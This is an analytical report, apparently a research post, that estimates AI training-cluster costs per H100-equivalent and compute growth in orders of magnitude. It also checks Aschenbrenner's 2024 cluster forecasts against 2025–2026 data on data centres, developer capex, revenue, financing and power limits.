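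Networking costs more than storage. In an analysis of H100 clusters that Aschenbrenner cited, processors made up 40% of the total cost and Nvidia's networking equipment another 13%. This helps explain why Bernstein's share for processors is so much lower than Epoch AI's 68% for all computing hardware, including the rest of the servers.

Nvidia estimates that AI data centers cost $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. The manufacturer Foxconn estimated $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 server racks, at $9.1 million each, make up 69% of that total.

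Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and a 14% overhead for cooling and other equipment. On those assumptions, electricity for a gigawatt of servers costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the yearly cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that doubling the price of electricity would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt (MW) US site worth about $10 billion by only $441 million. A power shortage can delay a project, but the price of electricity has little effect on how much compute a dollar buys.

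### What an H100-equivalent costs

The price of computing capacity is the cost of a gigawatt divided by the capacity it contains, which depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a GB200 chip as about 2.5.

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents. At $44 billion per gigawatt, each H100-equivalent costs about $35,000, including its share of the building. At the lower capital cost implied by Epoch AI's yearly model, each costs about $31,000.

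Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, looks more expensive per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion and its capacity at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. The 1.1 GW site has an ordinary cost of $32 billion per gigawatt, but it provides only about 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt of total power, while a site filled with GB200s would provide about 960,000.

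The $50,000 figure may also be too high. A 1.1 GW facility has about 0.85 GW of servers, which would cost $37 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. The $35 billion estimate is close to that, so it may reflect typical costs more than what Amazon paid. Amazon fills the site with its own Trainium chips, so it may have paid less than a company buying from Nvidia.

Larger sites planned for 2027 should be cheaper per unit of compute. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centre to be complete in September 2027, cost at least $100 billion and provide the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, which is at least $20,000 per H100-equivalent. A Vera Rubin site at Foxconn's $47 billion per gigawatt would have to provide 2.35 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt to match that price, almost twice as many as with GB200s.

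### From dollars to orders of magnitude

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent does 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-2. At New Carlisle's price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $100 billion buys 2 million of them. In 100 days they do 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 340 times the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4, or 2.5 OOMs more.

The table repeats the calculation for four budgets. The second and third columns use the GB200 price of $35,000, and the last three compare that price with those for New Carlisle and Fairwater.

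| Cost of cluster | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | OOMs above GPT-4 at $35,000 | At $50,000 | At $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 290,000 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| $50 billion | 1.4 million | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| $100 billion | 2.9 million | 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| $500 billion | 14 million | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

A run 2 OOMs above GPT-4 needs about 585,000 H100-equivalents, which cost $20 billion at the GB200 price, so Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions of dollars" was about right. A run 3 OOMs above GPT-4 needs 5.85 million, which cost about $205 billion at the GB200 price and $117 billion at Fairwater's. Aschenbrenner puts that cluster at $100 billion or more in one chapter and hundreds of billions in another, which is in line with these prices.

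The other assumptions matter as much as the cluster's total price. For a $100 billion cluster, cutting the cost per H100-equivalent from $50,000 to $20,000 adds 0.40 OOM, raising utilisation from 30% to 50% adds 0.22, and extending the run from 60 days to 180 adds 0.48. The cluster delivers 2.2 OOMs above GPT-4 with all three at the unfavourable end and 3.3 with all three at the favourable end. That 1.1 OOM spread is slightly more than a tenfold increase in budget would add.

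Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could in theory add another 0.3 OOM, but reinforcement learning lowers the total. If half the chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half to pretraining at 40%, average utilisation would be 25%, which would take 0.2 OOM off every figure in the table.

### Aschenbrenner's table of clusters

In June 2024, *Situational Awareness* set out what the largest training clusters would look like if training compute kept growing by 0.5 OOM a year.

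| Year | OOMs above the GPT-4 cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 2 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 3 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 4 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

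Aschenbrenner described these calculations as rough, but they have held up well so far. Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* names Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The 2026 row was a forecast, but the 2024 row hardly was, since Aschenbrenner wrote it that summer.

Aschenbrenner's power column assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every year. An H100 alone draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of cooling, networking and storage, so he was allowing for some improvement. With GB200s, the whole facility now draws almost exactly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. That figure would hold until 2030 only if chips stopped becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year.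 Four more years at that pace would cut the power for 100 million H100-equivalents from 100 GW to about 26 GW. Aschenbrenner expected smaller gains once chips were fully specialised for AI.

The cost column assumes that FLOP per dollar improves by about 35% a year. His GPT-4 cluster cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion. Eight years of improvement from 2022 would cut this by a factor of 11, to about $450 billion, less than half of his $1 trillion figure. If the improvement starts in 2024, the factor is 6 and the cost is about $830 billion. The later start makes more sense, because the $50,000 comes from the price of an H100, which was the current chip when he wrote. He also expected data centres to become more expensive because companies would have to build their own power supply. He thought the trillion-dollar cluster might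 equally well deliver 4.5 OOMs.

### How fast FLOP per dollar improves

Aschenbrenner's own evidence supports a rate of improvement in performance per dollar below 35% a year. He read Epoch AI's data as showing that the top machine-learning processors improved less than tenfold in a decade, which is under 26% a year. The H100 was about twice as fast as the A100 but cost about twice as much, so it brought no gain per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. Because the H100 can also use 8-bit numbers, he allowed a gain of perhaps 1.5x over two years, or 22% a year. He expected another 1.5x from the B100, an early Blackwell chip, but thought Nvidia had priced it unusually low to keep out competitors. He also expected progress to slow.

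Later prices fit his assumption better. If an H100 with its share of the cluster cost $50,000 in mid-2024, the GB200 price of $35,000 at the end of 2025 is an improvement of 27% a year. Fairwater's $20,000 would make it 33% a year up to September 2027, but New Carlisle's $50,000 would show no improvement. The 27% and 33% rates don't come from a consistent series, because the starting price is a rule of thumb, the later ones are estimates, and Fairwater is unfinished.

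Server prices also suggest that the cost of computing power falls sharply between chip generations. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculated that a 400 MW data centre could hold just under 3,300 groups of 72 H200s, which would cost a Chinese buyer over $13.8 billion. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the servers alone cost about $58,000 per H100-equivalent. On Epoch AI's figures, computing hardware for a GB200 site costs about $24,000 per H100-equivalent. Some of the difference arises because the ChinaTalk figure assumes Chinese prices and Nvidia's ready-made DGX systems, which large American companies probably do not buy.

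Speed per chip has grown faster than speed per dollar because newer chips cost more. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports Epoch AI's finding that performance per chip in AI supercomputers rose 1.6x a year. Using that figure for price-performance would make a forecast too optimistic.

A fair reading of this evidence is that FLOP per dollar improves by 20% to 35% a year, with Aschenbrenner's assumption at the top of that range. The exact rate makes a modest difference. Over six years, 25% a year multiplies FLOP per dollar by 3.8 and 35% a year multiplies it by 6.1, a gap of 0.2 OOM. Even 35% a year adds only 0.13 OOM annually, so for clusters to grow by 0.5 OOM a year, spending on the largest one must also grow about 2.3x a year. Most of the growth in Aschenbrenner's table therefore comes from larger budgets.

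### How much of the compute one run gets

The dollars-to-OOMs table assumes that one training run uses the whole cluster for 100 days, but developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of the research budget, or about 7% of the total. The spending figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

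A training run that uses 7% of a year's compute may need a much larger share of the chips while it is running, about a quarter if it lasts 100 days. For comparison, GPT-4.5 trained on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, which suggests around 200,000 in mid-2024, when the model was training. The run therefore used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips.

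By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If it had used all of them for one 100-day training run at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached 2.5 OOMs above GPT-4. A run on a quarter of them would have reached 1.9 OOMs above GPT-4. OpenAI's inference needs had also grown, and over 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

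Anthropic's split has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing does not show how much of this went to final training runs, because Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and does not disclose the split between training, research and serving.

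At companies with other large businesses, AI developers compete for chips with the rest of the company. According to Epoch AI, Google divides its compute among Google DeepMind, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers. This is partly why Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

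Running on half of the available chips reduces a training run's compute by 0.3 OOM, and running on a quarter reduces it by 0.6. At the GB200 price, $100 billion of equipment supports a run 2.7 OOMs above GPT-4 if the run uses every chip, but only 2.1 if it uses a quarter of them. A developer that wanted to reach 3 OOMs with a quarter of its chips would need about 23 million H100-equivalents in total, which would cost roughly $820 billion at the GB200 price or $470 billion at Fairwater's.

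This reduction applies to a company's total compute, but not necessarily to a single site. A developer could use a new data centre entirely for one training run, then use it to serve customers while older sites handled the experiments. The full figures in the table are therefore reasonable for a cluster built for training, but too high for a forecast that starts from a company's total spending on compute.

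## How fast capacity is being built, and who pays for it

A run 3 OOMs above GPT-4 needs almost six million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Whether anyone will have that many by 2028 depends on three quantities that grow at different rates: the size of the largest single site, the capacity one developer can use, and the world's total stock of AI chips. When one developer rents capacity from another, it gains what the other gives up, and the largest site and the world total stay the same. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

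The yearly rates in this table follow from Epoch AI's estimates of capacity and doubling times.

| Quantity | Latest estimate (H100-equivalents) | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 760,000 in May 2026 | 3.3x since August 2024 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million at the end of 2025 | 4.1x since the end of 2023 | 0.61 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million at the end of 2025 | 5.7x in 2025 | 0.76 |
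| World stock | 20 million sold by the end of 2025 | 3x in 2025 | 0.48 |
| New capacity worldwide | – | 2.5x since 2024 | 0.40 |

### The largest single site

In September 2024, the largest AI data center was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each later held the record, and by late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus held it with about 760,000. Epoch AI calculates that the record doubled every seven months over this period.

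That is faster than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or 0.40 OOM a year. Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or 0.36 OOM a year, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 0.16 OOM of the recent growth comes from better chips, which have raised computing capacity per watt by about 1.4x a year, in line with the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware overall.

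The next table sets the record, and the plans known in June 2026, beside a line that doubles every seven months.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 790,000 |
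| July 2026, planned | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million | 880,000 |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| November 2027, planned | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

Under the plans, no data center would set a new capacity record for fifteen months after Colossus 2, and Goodnight would then have only half the capacity that the trend implies. Hyperion would fall 29% (0.15 OOM) below the trend. If Hyperion is completed on schedule, record capacity would double every 8.4 months (0.43 OOM a year) between Prometheus and Hyperion, so the plans suggest a modest slowdown.

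The list may leave out some projects. Companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that began after June 2026 could still open in early 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers only 44% of the world's AI compute.

But plans also slip or shrink. Epoch AI had expected Microsoft's Fairwater to reach about 5 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. The June 2026 list shows the larger of the two Fairwater sites with 890,000 in February 2027, and no site reaching 5 million by January 2028. It is unclear whether Microsoft delayed the rest or Epoch AI changed its reading of the plans. Either way, the price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent calculated earlier for Fairwater is less certain.

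Colossus 2, by contrast, took the lead and still held it in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the list shows, would keep the record close to the trend until the end of 2026.

The largest cluster has matched Aschenbrenner's table almost exactly for 2024 and 2026. Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 is well below his 10 million for that year, but January is too early in the year for a fair comparison. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year from Colossus 1 in September 2024 gives 4.6 million in January 2028 and reaches 10 million only that September. If the largest cluster kept doubling in size every 8.4 months after Hyperion, it would pass 10 million in about January 2029, so on present plans it is running a few months behind Aschenbrenner's table.

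### What one developer can use

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed how its capacity has grown. It used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, growing about 3.1x, or 0.49 OOM, a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 17x over the two years, faster than power, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes a second estimate of OpenAI's compute, based on spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, this implies about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure nearly matches the 1.74 million estimated from power, but the 2024 figure is almost a third higher than the estimate from power, so estimated growth in 2025 is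 3.2x (0.51 OOM) instead of 4.5x (0.65 OOM).

Anthropic's growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, based on its cloud bills, and 1.19 million a year later, based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is not the best evidence, but Epoch AI allowed for a wide error and found that the known Amazon sites were consistent with the total. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7x in 2025, while its estimated capacity rose 5.7x. This could be because much of the new capacity arrived late in the year, and because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which may cost less to rent than Nvidia's.

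In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total.

A dollar normally buys more compute each year, so capacity should grow faster than spending, but this may not have happened in 2026. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of developers' shares of compute, noted that the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30% by May. In the third quarter, Anthropic ran short of compute and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A 4x rise in its spending could therefore mean less than a 4x rise in its capacity.

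Forecasts of power suggest similar growth. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which would mean about four times as many H100-equivalents as a year before. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, its power would grow 2.5x a year from 2025. With efficiency gains of 1.4x a year, its compute would grow 3.5x, or 0.54 OOM, a year. Training compute has grown somewhat faster since 2020, at 0.7 OOM a year. To stay on that trend, a developer would have to train for longer or use a larger share of its chips for training.

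### The world total and the headroom

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, because new chips take one or two quarters to install. The stock had tripled in a year, but it can't keep tripling unless annual additions also triple. According to Epoch AI, additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

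If about 13 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025 and sales grew 2.5x in 2026, the total would reach about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If sales grew 2.5x again in 2027, the total would reach about 137 million, 2.6 times the 2026 total. A cluster of 10 million in 2028 would therefore need less than a tenth of the world's chips.

Growth in capacity additions may be slowing further, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in volume. Shipments of Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, had doubled its shipments in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

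OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total AI compute because the two companies have taken a larger share of it. You's argument is that this can continue only while other users still have most of the chips. He estimated that the two companies had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if 16 million were operating worldwide, but 51% if only 12 million were.

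In You's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world total and grow 4x a year while that total grows 3x. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, as recent additions suggest, their share doubles in about eighteen months and reaches 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. Competition from the other three developers would use up the remaining capacity sooner.

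After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the industry. You calculated that sustaining growth of 4x a year would then require capital expenditure (capex) to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. His own inputs suggest a steeper rise, since capex would have to grow 3.1x a year if chips become 30% more cost-effective annually. The industry did better in 2025, when new capacity grew 2.7x while the largest cloud companies' capex grew 70%. At that ratio, capex would have to grow 2.5x a year. These rates would take capex from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so the trend could continue only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

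Aschenbrenner assumed growth of 0.5 OOM a year. That rate is a little easier to pay for, but it still requires capex to grow 2.0x to 2.4x a year once the headroom is gone.

### What the largest spenders plan

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. It puts their combined guidance for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Its comparison with 2024 implies that they spent about $250 billion that year, so meeting the guidance would mean growth of about 70% a year.

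The 2026 figure may mix two periods. Fitzgerald counts Microsoft's $170 billion as spending for 2026, while 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, applies it in one place to the financial year ending in June 2027 and in another to the calendar year 2027. Microsoft had lowered the figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, so the cut reflected construction delays rather than a lack of money.

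Amazon said it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies goes as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. These figures imply that spending will grow roughly 1.4x to 1.6x, slower than in 2026. With the same allowance for better chips as before, new capacity would grow 1.8x to 2.5x in 2027, or 0.25 to 0.40 OOM, so the recent 2.5x a year is the most these plans support.

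SpaceX could raise the total considerably. It expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and plans $278 billion for 2027 to expand its Colossus sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. If the other four spend $1 trillion, SpaceX would account for two-fifths of the five companies' increase in 2027, so the total would depend unusually heavily on one company's ability to raise money.

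Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier, according to Epoch AI. You's figure of 3% is higher because it compares global AI capex, at the rate expected for 2026, with US GDP.

### Whether revenue can sustain it

The best argument that spending will continue is the growth in what customers pay. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share.

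Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made its accounts public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, but four quarters at 47% would still multiply revenue by 4.7. Annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

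Profits have been less steady. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Anthropic then had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan attributes the latest loss mainly to expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but according to *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (Anews, 2026), $94.3 billion of it reflected changes in the value of financing agreements as Anthropic's valuation rose, which has little bearing on whether selling access to Claude pays for the chips.

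Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. More than $70 billion is due within twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay the first year's bills even if revenue stops growing. After that, the commitments average more than $100 billion a year until 2030. That is more than a year's revenue at the October rate, so the contracts make sense only if revenue grows several times over.

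A rough calculation gives the same answer for the industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, and the yearly cost of $8.5 billion is 22% of that. At that ratio, if the four big spenders invest $1.7 trillion over 2026 and 2027, the equipment will cost about $390 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If AI companies in general spend the same share, they need about $650 billion a year in revenue to cover that cost. In June 2026, the generative AI industry was earning at a rate of around $175 billion a year, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite from the research firm Exponential View.

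Revenue would therefore have to rise 3.7-fold. That figure overstates the gap, because some of the capital spending pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and the systems that choose advertisements. If revenue kept growing at the rates of the past three years, AI companies would close the gap by late 2027. If revenue growth fell to 50% a year, closing the gap would take more than three years, by which time some of the chips would be near the end of their useful life.

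You and Bye do not claim to know whether revenue will keep growing this fast. The surge in 2026 came largely from coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Growth could slow once most programmers have them, as OpenAI's did after ChatGPT's first year, but better models could also open up new markets, each with its own period of rapid growth. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports.

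### Whether investors will keep paying

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but most no longer can. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter only Microsoft had positive free cash flow, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders.

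Lenders have so far been willing to finance both large technology companies and younger ones. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for the construction of five sites.

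The loan terms reflect the risk lenders saw. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and pays 8.5%. Google backs part of the rent on the five sites. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. It also noted that Broadcom and its partners intended to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, about fifteen times the debt raised for Anthropic's buildout.

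Suppliers' support makes this growth possible but also concentrates the risk. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC were among the buyers of $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its public offering, according to Head Topics. Most of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, or make parts for companies that do. If demand for AI fell, the borrower and the companies that fund it or guarantee its debt would lose income at the same time, just when lenders would call on the guarantees.

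At the end of October, the four big spenders lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Weak growth in Google's search business contributed to the fall, so concern about capex was not the only cause. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion, when investors had become more doubtful about the returns.

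Three weeks later, Anthropic sold shares in the same markets at $83 each, above its intended range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81 billion, and the share price rose by over 30% on the first day, taking the company's value to about $2 trillion, according to Anews. By November 2026 investors had become more selective, but they were still funding AI.

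Funding for 2027 looks fairly safe because companies have already signed many of the contracts. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. Spending after 2027 depends on future revenue. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a loss of investor confidence in mid-2027 would affect its compute mainly in the second half of 2028.

If capex stopped growing, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing, but more slowly. If the stock reaches 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and capex stays flat from then on, with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year and none retired, the stock would grow about 1.8x in 2028 and 1.6x in 2029, or 0.25 and 0.20 orders of magnitude. Developers with access to other companies' chips could increase their own compute faster than that for as long as more of those chips were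 available.

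## Limits from power, chips, memory and networks

More spending adds compute only if factories can make the chips, power companies can supply the sites, and the chips can work together on one training run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined these limits and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 4 OOMs more. We can now check several of the study's assumptions against evidence from 2025 and 2026.

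### From a supply to a largest run

Epoch AI considered four limits separately: power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, which is the unavoidable delay each time chips calculate and exchange results. For power and chips, it projected the supply in 2030, estimated the share one developer could give to one training run, and calculated how many FLOP that share could support in two to nine months. Most inputs were ranges, which a simulation combined into a range for the largest possible run.

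The power estimate started from US data centre capacity, which was about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for training, so one run could draw about 8 GW. Uncertainty about each step widened the estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW.

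| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.7–4.2 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 3.0–5.0 |
| Chips available to one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.7–5.4 |
| Data links between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ | 4.2–6.0 |
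| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 5.2–6.7 |

The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power was a tighter limit, with a multi-site range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Extending the past trend gives the same number, because the largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year would multiply that by 4,096. The study is therefore best read as a check on whether physical limits would stop the trend before 2030. It left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

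### What a gigawatt can train

A site full of GB200s has about 960,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt of total power. At 40% utilisation, a gigawatt of these chips does 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is 2.2 OOMs above GPT-4. The next table extends the calculation to larger sites, longer runs and 2030 chips, assuming energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. The entries are OOMs above GPT-4.

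| Total power | 100 days, GB200s | Nine months, GB200s | 100 days, 2030 chips | Nine months, 2030 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 GW | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 GW | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 16 GW | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

A run in 2030 that is 4 OOMs above GPT-4 would thus need 16 GW for 100 days, or 6 GW for nine months. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the power needed in either case. The 2024 study also got 6 GW, but it assumed both 8-bit training and runs three times as long as the 72 days Meta took for Llama 3.1 405B.

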